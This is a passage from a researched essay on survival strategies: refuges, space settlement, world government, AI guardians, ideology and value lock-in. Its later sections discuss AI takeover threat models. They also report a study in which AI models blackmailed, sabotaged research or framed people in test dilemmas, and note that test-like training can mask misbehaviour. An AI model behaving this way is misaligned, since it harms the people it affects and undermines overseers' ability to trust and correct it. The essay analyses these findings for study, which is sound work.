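Both estimates are very rough. A submarine gets new supplies from port after a few months, whereas the refuge would have to support itself for decades, and Jebari gives no running costs for it. The lunar figure is almost 9 billion dollars per colonist, so a city of a million would cost dozens of times the world's yearly economic output. Settlement on Musk's scale makes sense only if the cost per person falls several thousandfold, which he hopes to achieve with large reusable rockets. Baum and colleagues suggest that refuges in space could share costs with scientific,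 political or commercial missions. Jebari is still probably right that the refuge on Earth would cost less than the lunar colony, since both need power, food and clean air, but the colony also needs rockets to deliver all its people and supplies.

### What would another refuge add?

Beckstead doubts that even a cheap refuge would add much, because many people already live in places that would serve as refuges. In 2014 the United States had 59 nuclear submarines, whose crews of over 100 could stay underwater for more than 90 days. Switzerland had shelters for its whole population, with about four and a half months of food. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples knew how to survive without modern technology.

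He describes building a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will then help civilisation recover when nobody else could. Most catastrophes on his list don't meet all these conditions. Some would destroy the refuge too, and others would leave plenty of survivors outside. Climate change and nearby supernovae could damage the environment for longer than anyone could usefully hide. He finds only two proposed disasters in which the residents might be the only survivors of the initial destruction: an engineered pandemic and a "cobalt bomb", a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radioactive fallout. He thinks both are unlikely to kill everyone else.

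The existing refuges have serious gaps. Submarines have to come home within months, and their crews have been mostly male. Uncontacted peoples are vulnerable to common diseases, and Beckstead concedes that they might be less likely than others to rebuild an advanced civilisation. That hardly matters to someone who cares only about bare survival, but a refuge full of engineers and doctors may do more than an isolated tribe to preserve humanity's potential. Beckstead sees the most promise in keeping skilled people, food and tools together, since scattered survivors might struggle to organise. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* presents converted nuclear submarines as a cheaper way to fill some of these gaps, describing them as one of the most cost-effective options.

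Beckstead suspects that money spent on preventing pandemics and nuclear war, or on ways to feed the world after a disaster, would do more good than money spent on refuges, but he doesn't calculate this. His case against refuges is strongest for the disasters he examines. He extends it to unforeseen disasters by assuming that they would resemble those, which nobody can check.

### Could expansion make extinction more likely?

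The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space is itself an existential threat, and that people should put it off for at least several centuries. The Space Review lists six dangers from the book. Worlds might go to war, or use asteroids as weapons. Military pressure from space might weaken arms treaties and push Earth towards a totalitarian world government. Settlers might evolve into new species that care little about humans, and their many new technologies might create unforeseeable threats.

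Deudney warns in Open Forum's *Planet wars* that the technology for pushing an asteroid away from Earth is essentially the same as that for pushing one towards it. He wrote this before September 2022, when NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately struck a small asteroid and changed its orbit. He would keep deflection, because an impact will come sooner or later, but give a group of leading states the sole right to practise it.

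The Space Review replies that asteroids make poor weapons. Saving Earth from an asteroid only requires speeding it up or delaying it by a few minutes, but hitting Earth with one requires predicting its path very precisely, often years ahead, while anyone tracking it has time to respond. A government with nuclear weapons would have little reason to use one. This is a good reply for ordinary wars, but it is weaker for a group that wants to kill everyone, which could wait for years and wouldn't care where the asteroid landed.

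Torres, drawing on Deudney, argues that in the much more distant future, as people spread to other stars, evolution and technological enhancement would divide them into species with different languages, religions and ways of thinking. These species would find it hard to trust one another. Each would arm itself in case of attack, and its neighbours would take those arms as a threat and build more, even if everyone wanted peace. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. On Earth, a government can keep the peace between citizens who distrust each other, but a message to the planet Gliese 581 d takes more than 20 years, so no government could respond in time. Deterrence might also fail, because a victim with billions of possible attackers might not know whom to punish.

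Ćirković objects that Torres treats settling Mars and settling the galaxy as the same. The objection is right, and it weakens much of Torres's argument when applied to any plan that people could carry out soon. A message takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. Ćirković compares communication delays of years or decades to those in ancient empires, and thinks that only much longer delays would have some of the effects Torres describes.

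He also expects enhanced descendants to lose their aggression, because it comes from natural selection. This is less convincing, because frightened people who can't verify each other's intentions can fall into a security dilemma even if none of them is aggressive.

A review of *Dark Skies* in The New Atlantis calls each of Deudney's arguments strong, but says that together they are so averse to risk that they make almost any action or inaction unacceptable. Staying on Earth is also dangerous, and an article in The Space Review criticises Deudney for never comparing a future on Earth with one in space. The article's own comparison clearly favours settlement, but it assumes an advanced society in space that can survive alone and repopulate the Earth. Rivalry could begin with the first bases, long before any of them could do that. In the earlier example, a settlement cut the risk of extinction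 from 5% to 4.5%. Rivalry with the settlement would cancel that benefit if it raised the chance of a disaster on Earth from 5% to about 5.6%.

### Moon and Mars plans in late 2026

Nobody is close to building a settlement that could survive without Earth. Starship, the SpaceX rocket that Musk wants to use for Mars, first reached orbit on 28 September 2026. It released its satellites, but SpaceX ended the flight early for safety, according to Scripps News' *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). Starship still has "major capabilities to demonstrate" before it can fly complete missions to the Moon or Mars, according to Jones's *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (2026).

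Musk now puts the Moon first. In February 2026 he said that a city there might take less than 10 years, and one on Mars more than 20. In December he said he hoped to land an uncrewed Starship on Mars in five or six years, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026). The Moon is quicker to reach, but its weaker gravity makes it a less promising place to raise children.

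NASA also plans a Moon base. Its Artemis III mission will send four astronauts into low Earth orbit in 2027 to test systems for later landings (NASA, 2026). The first landing should follow in 2028, according to Beckinger's *How NASA’s Artemis III Lander Test Will Pave Way for Moon Landings* (2026). NASA hasn't yet chosen between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin, and *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency will wait for test results before deciding.

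Even on Musk's timetable, a Martian city would not exist until after 2046, well past Ord's median date for transformative AI. People could build an underground refuge much sooner, but it would give little protection if that AI turned hostile.

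## Would a single world power or a superintelligent AI secure survival?

Refuges and settlements help only after prevention has failed. Another kind of committed strategy would give one authority, such as a world government, a dominant state or a superintelligent AI, the power to stop anyone, anywhere, from causing a catastrophe. This strategy is most appealing when a single laboratory or army could harm everyone, because one careless country then endangers all the others.

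### The urn of inventions

The best-known argument for such an authority is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), although he stops short of recommending one. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back because they can't un-invent a technology. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which he attributes to luck.

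The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some metal and a piece of glass would have been enough. Szilard could have asked his colleagues to keep quiet, but explaining why would have spread the secret. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. It could have confiscated all batteries and glass, but bombs would probably have destroyed several cities first.

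The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

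By "devastation" he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could survive that, so anyone who wants a world authority to secure survival needs a stronger hypothesis about existential catastrophe. He mentions such a hypothesis but does not pursue it. He considers even the weaker hypothesis about devastation an open question, though he thinks nobody should be at all confident that it is false.

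| Type of vulnerability | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes" | Very effective policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use destructive weapons | "Safe first strike" | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people each do slight harm for their own benefit | "Worse global warming", of perhaps 15–20°C | Global governance, sometimes with closer policing |
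| 0 | A useful technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution before using it |

If nuclear weapons were easy to make, even a tiny share of destructive people would be too many. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people, each able to destroy a city.

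Fear alone could lead a government to attack if it could strike first without retaliation. During the Cold War, both superpowers hid nuclear missiles in submarines, so neither could expect to escape retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had reason to strike first, for fear that the other would. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligence could be dangerous in a similar way, because a developer that waited until its AI was safe might lose to a less careful one.

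A world authority would do little about hidden dangers, which Bostrom defines as cases where even well-coordinated people would go ahead, unaware of the danger. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would not contribute. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had also calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and luckily they were right.

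### Why milder measures might not be enough

Stopping all technological development would cause permanent stagnation, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe in itself. Developing protective technologies before dangerous ones would give humanity more time, but it wouldn't be enough if protection remained much harder than destruction.

Reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would also achieve little. Bostrom suggests that halving it might cut the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers are needed to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed could be anything from one to a million, with each of the six tenfold ranges equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. That gap is about 0.3 of a tenfold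 range, so the chance is about 5%. With three tenfold ranges instead of six, it is about 10%.

He therefore considers what it would take to stop everyone. In his "High-tech Panopticon", every citizen wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. The officers can then question the wearer or send police or a drone. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1% of global economic output. Strong global governance would also be necessary, to compel reluctant states to run such a system and to stop states attacking one another. For the purposes of the hypothesis, a single superpower able to impose its will in an emergency could provide that governance.

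Waiting for a black ball to appear before building a surveillance system might leave too little time, since the system could take many years to build and somebody might publish instructions for a new weapon at any time. Bostrom suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, though he admits that this would be a risk even if nobody intended to turn it on. To make abuse harder, the system could require several independent parties to agree before it operates.

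He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. He would start with narrower measures, such as requiring background checks in some biology laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

### When one government is worse than many

A single authority would help most where a failure in one country is enough to cause disaster. Suppose a small group anywhere could kill billions, and each of the 193 member states of the United Nations has an independent 99% chance of stopping every attempt on its territory. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14%. A world government could force the laxest states to match the strictest, but it would still have to police the same territories. To have a 99% chance of stopping every attempt worldwide, it would have to cut the chance of failure in each territory from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 19,000.

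Having many governments is an advantage against tyranny, because even one free country can preserve an alternative. The economist Bryan Caplan develops this point in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, even though their policies starved millions. Later leaders made the reforms, at times when conditions were comparatively good, and they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A totalitarian state could cut itself off from such comparisons, but it would then fall behind, and its rivals might eventually overwhelm it.

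A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so its officials would see no better society elsewhere, and it could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it. Caplan also worries about technologies that would solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose secret sceptics in the ruling party, or drugs that keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

He estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25% if it falls to one. He describes these numbers as guesswork, but they allow a rough comparison with the dangers a world government might prevent.

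Suppose a world government halves the risk of every other existential catastrophe but raises the chance of lasting tyranny from 0.1% to 25%. If that tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe and is independent of the others, the chance of avoiding all of them is as follows.

| Other existential risk | Separate countries | World government |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 per century for ten centuries | 16% | 31% |
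| 1% per century for ten centuries | 90% | 71% |
| 1 in 6 for one century, then almost none | 83% | 69% |

On these assumptions, a world government is better over ten centuries only if the other risks would otherwise exceed about 5.5% per century. The last row matters most if nearly all the danger falls within the next hundred years. In that case, humanity would be accepting a long-lasting risk of tyranny to reduce a temporary risk. A temporary authority that people could dissolve afterwards might avoid this.

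Caplan concedes that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without drastic action. But he thinks people have often been too quick to believe they were doomed without it. Totalitarian governments may also be bad at noticing threats, since their subjects are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Once such governments take a goal seriously, however, they can pursue it very effectively. Stalin's scientists, for example, built nuclear weapons remarkably fast.

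Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically but worries about what it might become later. The legal scholar Ilya Somin adds in a Cato Institute article that people harmed by a world government's policies would have no other country to move to.

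Other writers doubt that tyranny could last for ever. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. In *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, an evolutionary psychologist argues that an oppressed species would change biologically over evolutionary time, perhaps becoming better at resisting. This is a fair objection to the word "permanent", but little comfort to people living under the regime. The objection also fails if the regime controls reproduction, as Caplan fears.

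### Protection without a central authority

Even a government that never became a dictatorship might serve some people's interests while claiming to protect everyone. Hobson and Corry (2023) raise this problem in *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?*, replying to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who proposed in 2020 extending the logic of national security to humanity as a whole. When leaders convince people that something threatens their survival, they can justify emergency measures that the public would normally reject. Hobson and Corry point out that existential risks are often distant and uncertain, so those measures might spread widely and have no obvious end. They also warn that a global security elite might decide what "humanity" needs in ways that extend existing international hierarchies.

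They treat Bostrom's surveillance proposal as the most dramatic example of this thinking, but overstate his position by saying he advocates it. Their argument doesn't settle whether surveillance would prevent extinction, but it does weaken the case that a world authority would be reliable. Bostrom wants to suppress only activities that a very large majority strongly opposes, and someone would have to keep the authority within that limit after it had become stronger than everyone else.

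In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Duettmann, Peterson and Miller (2017) look for ways to reduce existential risks that avoid the dangers of centralised solutions. They treat trustworthy cybersecurity as a prerequisite, which makes sense because an attacker who controls the computers can disable any protection that runs on them. They open the paper with James Madison's remark that a government must be able to control the governed and must also control itself.

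Whether decentralised protection is enough depends mainly on how well defence can keep up with attack. Disease monitoring and air filters can protect people from a new virus without a world government, and each country that adopts them makes the virus less dangerous. If any small group could build a nuclear bomb from household materials, there might be no comparable defence. So the case for a single authority is strongest for technologies that are cheap, extremely destructive and impossible to defend against, though nobody knows whether people will invent one.

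### Many copies or one intelligent system

More generally, Eubanks compares surviving by being many with surviving by being smart. Life on Earth takes the first approach by producing vast numbers of varied organisms, some of which survive each disaster because they happen to differ from the ones that die. A single intelligent system, such as a unified civilisation or an AI, has no spare copies, so it has to predict every fatal danger before meeting it.

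Eubanks illustrates the difference with a game. On each turn the environment is deadly, neutral or favourable, and a player decides in advance whether to act or wait. Acting extends the player's life if the environment is favourable and ends it if the environment is deadly. Suppose that odd-numbered turns are normally favourable, but every odd multiple of 999 is deadly. A single player who has learned to act on every odd turn will die on turn 999. In a varied population, some players happen to wait on that turn, and they multiply until the next disaster on turn 2,997.

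The intelligent player could survive by finding the fuller rule in time, but a long run of safe turns would not reveal the exception. The game understates this player's danger in one respect, because waiting is always safe in the game, while in real environments a civilisation that only watches can be killed, for example by an asteroid. On the other hand, variety would add danger as well as protection if one player's mistake could kill all the others, as it could with an engineered pandemic.

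A single system must also predict its own behavior. Eubanks imagines an intelligent robot whose most basic rule forbids self-destruction. To survive forever, it has to be able to repair and improve itself, and this ability also lets it rewrite the rule. It would have to check whether any change could lead, through later changes, to dropping the rule. Eubanks argues that a system can't fully predict something as complex as itself, and compares this to the halting problem, Alan Turing's proof that no single procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop.

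But Turing's theorem is about all programs, and the designers of a guardian need to understand only one. It is easy to prove that a program which counts to ten will stop, and that one which repeats the same step forever will not. Engineers can choose designs that make such proofs possible, for instance by having a fixed component reject any change that might remove the rule against self-destruction. They can also prove one fact about a system without predicting everything it does. For example, they don't need to know which cars will arrive to show that a traffic light will never turn green in both directions.

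Eubanks accepts that people may be able to predict what a particular program will do, and mentions researchers who hoped to build tools that work on 99.9% of programs written by humans. The remaining difficulty is practical, because an AI able to protect the world would be vastly more complicated than a traffic light, and "don't let humanity come to harm" is much harder to define than "don't destroy yourself".

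Eubanks nevertheless multiplies the survival chance of any single intelligent system by 1 − Ω, where Ω is a number defined by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It is the probability that a program stops if someone generates it at random, one bit at a time:

Ω = the sum of 2^−|p| over every program p that stops,

where |p| is the length of the program in bits. Nobody can compute all the digits of Ω, so Eubanks calls this factor an unknown "complexity tax" on survival.

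This step is a mistake. Engineers don't generate guardians at random, so the share of random programs that stop can't be used to estimate the chance that a particular guardian will fail. Stopping is also different from failing. Many programs stop because they have finished their work, and one frozen in an endless loop has failed but never stops.

The value of Ω also depends on the programming language. If we put a 1 in front of every program in a language and add one new program, a single 0, that stops immediately, a random program has an even chance of being the new one, so Ω becomes ½ + Ω/2. If the new program runs forever instead, Ω becomes Ω/2. A change of notation can't alter a real system's chance of surviving, so 1 − Ω can't measure that chance. The argument is sensible only as a warning that a single guardian has to guard against its own changes as well as outside threats.

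### AI as a guardian

A superintelligent AI might do the work of both Bostrom's police and his world government. It could watch for dangerous experiments, detect new diseases early, design vaccines and prevent any state from launching nuclear weapons. Unlike human officials, it wouldn't get tired, and it might examine private data without revealing the data to anyone. Long survival requires the hazard rate to keep falling, and an AI that was good enough at prediction could keep reducing it as it learned.

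A superintelligent AI might also last much longer than any human institution. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work humans can, would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values and pursue them competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human institutions drift because their members die, disagree and reinterpret the founders' words. An AI institution could store an exact record of its goals, along with a copy of a mind that understands them. It could consult that mind if a question came up in a million years, and it could reset any system whose goals had begun to change.

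Digital records could last so long because of ordinary error correction. Suppose each copy of a bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. With three copies and a majority vote, the bit is lost only if at least two flip, and the chance of that is about 3 in a trillion. More copies reduce it further. But error correction also preserves any mistakes in the original goals. Finnveden and his co-authors also require the institution to be powerful enough to defeat any challenger, which is easiest to imagine if most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up.

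Everything that makes such an institution dependable would also make a tyranny dependable. An AI doesn't have to die, so it would remove the succession problem that Caplan considers so important in the fall of totalitarian regimes. The philosopher William MacAskill, summarising his paper *Persistent Path-Dependence*, lists AI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power among the developments that could shape the future for extremely long periods. He isn't very confident they will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to make steering them well very valuable.

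Staying safe can also conflict with staying the same. Eubanks's single system has to keep learning, because new dangers may not follow the old rules. A guardian would therefore need to revise its beliefs about the world without ever revising its goals. That may be possible, but new discoveries can change what a goal means. For example, an AI told to protect humans would eventually have to decide whether genetically altered descendants or digital copies of people count as human.

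### Would it keep the values people gave it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that an attempt to build a superintelligent guardian would kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers "grow" modern AI instead of designing it. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody understands in detail what goals result. Evolution favoured humans who ate enough and had children, but humans later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to go wrong in a similar way, producing an AI whose preferences match its developers' wishes in training but diverge from them once it has more options.

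A superintelligence could kill people without hating them, because its goals might require the energy and materials they depend on, and it would be able to take them. Developers could correct mistakes in weaker systems, but the first serious mistake in a system powerful enough to take over would leave nobody to correct it. If this argument is right, the power to overrule everyone, which an AI would need to serve as a guardian, is also what makes it so dangerous.

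Much depends on whether the values that developers train into AI hold in new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) gives some evidence from current models. It tested versions of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 initially misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this training, to about 1%.

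They got the same improvement from one twenty-eighth as much text by training the model on quite different examples, in which a human user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Training the model to advise people well improved its behaviour in ethical dilemmas of its own. It also did better on a broader automated test of misbehaviour than the models trained on imitations of the original dilemmas. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the values Anthropic wants it to have and on stories about admirable AIs, and blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

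This is good evidence against the idea that trained values never carry over to new situations. However, the blackmail test alone would have given too optimistic a picture of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than some later models did. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on situations like those in a test can make misbehaviour harder to detect without substantially reducing it elsewhere.

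An AI guardian would need to be far more dependable than the models in these experiments. The dilemmas were deliberately tempting, so the rates of misbehavior don't show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. But if a guardian faced one such temptation a year and had an independent 1% chance of giving in each time, its chance of going a century without giving in would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Running many copies of the same AI wouldn't help much, because they would share its flaws. None of these experiments involves a model that could overpower its developers, so they can't settle whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right about one that could.

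Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, backed by inspections of powerful computer chips and by force against anyone who defies it. This would require some of the global governance that Bostrom describes, but much less than a world government, since inspectors can find large data centres without watching every citizen. If better methods let people build dangerous AI with fewer chips, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of computers, and enforcing the treaty could eventually require surveillance closer to Bostrom's Panopticon.

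## Can an ideology secure survival?

World governments and AI guardians would try to stop people from causing a catastrophe. An ideology, meaning a shared set of beliefs about how society works and how people should live, might instead persuade people not to risk one.

An ideology can survive disasters that kill many of the people who believe in it, so its survival doesn't show that it protects them. Confucianism was a fairly obscure school until it rose unexpectedly under China's Han dynasty, and it then stayed influential for over a thousand years, according to *Short summary of What We Owe the Future*. It outlived several dynasties and the Mongol conquest, in which millions of Chinese people died.

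The best argument for relying on an ideology is that it can do things governments and markets do badly. Strangers who share beliefs can cooperate without contracts or police. Parents and teachers can pass the beliefs on long after the founders have died. Believers may also make sacrifices for people born centuries later, who can't vote, buy anything or return the favour.

An ideology can't replace policing if one person can destroy a city, because a few people would always reject the ideology. It would help more with dangers that only large organisations can create, because a government can't build a new weapon if enough scientists refuse to work on it.

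### Jonas's ethics of responsibility

The philosopher Hans Jonas tried to work out an ethic for protecting humanity's future. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he argues that older moral rules, such as loving one's neighbour, deal with people who are alive at the same time. Those rules were enough when actions had mostly short-lived effects, but modern technology lets people cause irreversible changes that build up over generations, and their power to act has outgrown their ability to foresee the results.

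Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, one version of which is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He knew that logic alone couldn't justify it. Kant had asked people to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow without contradiction, but Jonas saw no contradiction in the idea that humanity might one day end.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, Jonas looked for a justification in nature. All living things strive to stay alive, so he thought purpose and value exist in nature, and that humans must protect them because only humans can take responsibility. Berdinesen (2017), in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, explains that Jonas's model was the duty of parents, who care for a child without expecting anything in return. Many philosophers deny that facts about nature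 can create duties, so this justification is unlikely to persuade everyone.

Jonas's practical advice was to use a "heuristics of fear". People should imagine the worst that a technology might do, and give predictions of disaster more weight than predictions of success. He held that they must never stake humanity's existence on a gamble. This advice is hard to follow when every option is a gamble. Suppose using a new technology has a 1% chance of causing extinction, but not using it leaves a 5% chance of an extinction that it would have prevented. Jonas's rule seems to forbid both choices.

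Jonas also doubted that democracies would follow his rule, since elected governments answer only to people who are already alive. "The non-existent has no lobby," he wrote in 1972. In the book he admired Marxism's ability to inspire sacrifice, and considered whether an ecological crisis might require a well-meaning tyranny, or even a "noble lie" to make people accept a harder life. Berdinesen reads him as willing to support a temporary green dictatorship if the situation required it. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’*, thinks the talk of tyranny was meant to frighten people into choosing restraint before anyone had to force it on them. Dinneen also points out that Jonas hoped the grim truth might inspire people without any lie.

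On either reading, the ethic is hard to judge by its results. Jonas thought it would be unjust to mock people whose warnings didn't come true, because the warnings might have prevented the disaster. That is fair, but no disaster follows a false alarm either. If rulers also lie about the danger, citizens have almost no way to tell a successful warning from a mistaken one.

### Popper on predicting history

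The philosopher Karl Popper thought that nobody could know where history was heading. He used the word "historicism" for the belief that history follows laws that allow people to predict its course, and he considered Marxism a leading example. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his argument from the 1957 edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
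2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. Therefore historicists are attempting something impossible.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since physicists' discoveries about the atom changed war. Popper defended the second by arguing that people who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it.

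Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people don't know yet, then nobody knows it now, but that doesn't prove there will be any. People can also predict some inventions in outline. In the early 1900s, some people expected television without knowing how to build it. And a Marxist could be right that capitalism will collapse even if most other events come as a surprise.

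These are good objections, and they undermine Popper's claim to have refuted historicism by logic alone, but they do much less to support the claim that an ideology will secure survival. The collapse of capitalism is a single event that might happen whatever else people discover. Anyone who promises that humanity will survive has to rule out every fatal danger, including those that depend on discoveries nobody has made. Mises Wire itself predicts that unforeseen knowledge will influence history.

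Popper's argument still allows people to predict what will happen under particular conditions. They can reasonably say, for example, that keeping thousands of nuclear missiles on alert makes an accidental war more likely. Popper also distinguished laws from trends, which last only as long as the conditions that produce them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought long-range forecasts work only for systems that are "well-isolated, stationary and recurrent", like the solar system. So if a creed had kept the peace for five hundred years, that would be a trend, and a new weapon could end it.

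A society could try to become more predictable by preventing change. Popper's example was Sparta, which censored its citizens and strictly limited their contact with foreigners. It became a dominant military power but contributed almost nothing to science. A world run like Sparta might invent few new weapons, but it would probably also never learn to deflect an asteroid.

### The Soviet famine and the missing people

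Popper wanted governments to change one institution at a time, watch the results and correct their mistakes. He called this "piecemeal social engineering". Utopian planners try to remake all of society at once, so they can't tell which change caused which result. They also need great power to carry out the plan, and people with that much power tend to silence the critics who could tell them it was failing.

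For example, from the late 1920s, Stalin's government forced Soviet peasants to give up their land and join collective farms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that production fell sharply and some 10 million people died, partly from mass starvation and partly because the authorities murdered peasants who resisted.

Stalin announced in 1934 that the country had 168 million people. A census in January 1937 counted only about 162 million. The government annulled the census, arrested the officials who had run it and shot some of them. A new census in 1939, run by statisticians who had learned what could happen to them if they reported the truth, gave a more welcome figure of about 170 million.

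The Communist Party nevertheless stayed in power until 1991. Its ideology outlasted the famine by more than half a century, but that did nothing for the millions who had died. The regime eventually changed, which would have been impossible after an extinction.

Even Popper failed to recognise the danger when he wrote his main political works in the late 1930s and early 1940s. He regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, and the outside world did not yet know the full extent of the deaths. A government that can't find out that its own people are starving is unlikely to notice a less visible threat in time. But one case can't show how often ideologies lead to such disasters, and governments without any grand plan also hide their failures.

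### Value lock-in

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares a culture to molten glass, which people can shape easily until it sets. Many schools of philosophy competed in ancient China before Confucianism prevailed. He worries that the whole world may now be in a similar period, and that one set of values could soon become permanent, perhaps with the help of AI, which he calls value lock-in. Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, describes it as the point when the values that control people's actions stop changing.

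MacAskill would rather lock in open-minded, morally exploratory values than narrow-minded ones, but in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he says removing the risk of lock-in altogether would be even better. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticizes him for giving no measure of how changeable a society is and little evidence that ours is unusually so. MacAskill himself writes of a "single global culture", which could mean that many of society's values are already hard to change.

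Suppose the risk of extinction is 1% per century, which gives humanity a 37% chance of surviving a hundred centuries. Suppose also that an ideology raises or lowers that risk by half a percentage point for as long as people hold it.

| Effect of the ideology | Chance of surviving 100 centuries if people have a 10% chance of abandoning it each century | Chance if they never abandon it |
|---|---|---|
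| Lowers the risk to 0.5% per century | 39% | 61% |
| Raises the risk to 1.5% per century | 35% | 22% |

An ideology has to last to help much, but a mistake in one that lasts does far more damage. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* looks for present choices with predictable effects that could last about as long as those of extinction. Popper's argument suggests that predictability will be harder to achieve than persistence, since entrenching a rule is easier than knowing what it will do after a thousand years of new discoveries.

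### Fanaticism

People who are determined to keep an ideology at any cost may become fanatics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* identifies three features shared by Nazism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism: complete certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. It counts fanaticism as an important cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Taiping Rebellion and the Second World War.

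None of those atrocities came close to killing everyone, so they are only indirect evidence about extinction. The greater danger may be a permanent dystopia. *David Althaus's Shortform* warns that fanatics may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on "wrongdoers", who could include everyone who doesn't share their ideology. If such people controlled the whole world, they could make that suffering permanent.

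A reader commenting on *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* objects that confident people with apparently reasonable beliefs can also support mass violence. The reader cites Indonesia's anti-communist purge of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and 1 million people and received encouragement and intelligence from Western powers. The example suggests looking at what people are willing to do for their beliefs, as well as how extreme the beliefs sound, though it doesn't show that all ideologies are equally dangerous.

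An ideology of survival would be especially prone to fanaticism. Followers who believe that only their doctrine prevents extinction will see every critic as a threat to humanity and almost any punishment as proportionate.

### Acceleration, a halt to AI, and degrowth

Some people want to develop technology as fast as possible. They point out that delay is dangerous too, since new technologies could prevent pandemics, provide clean energy and protect people from natural disasters. Economists have built a model in which faster growth can lower total risk. But acceleration is hard to reverse, because nobody can un-invent a dangerous technology.

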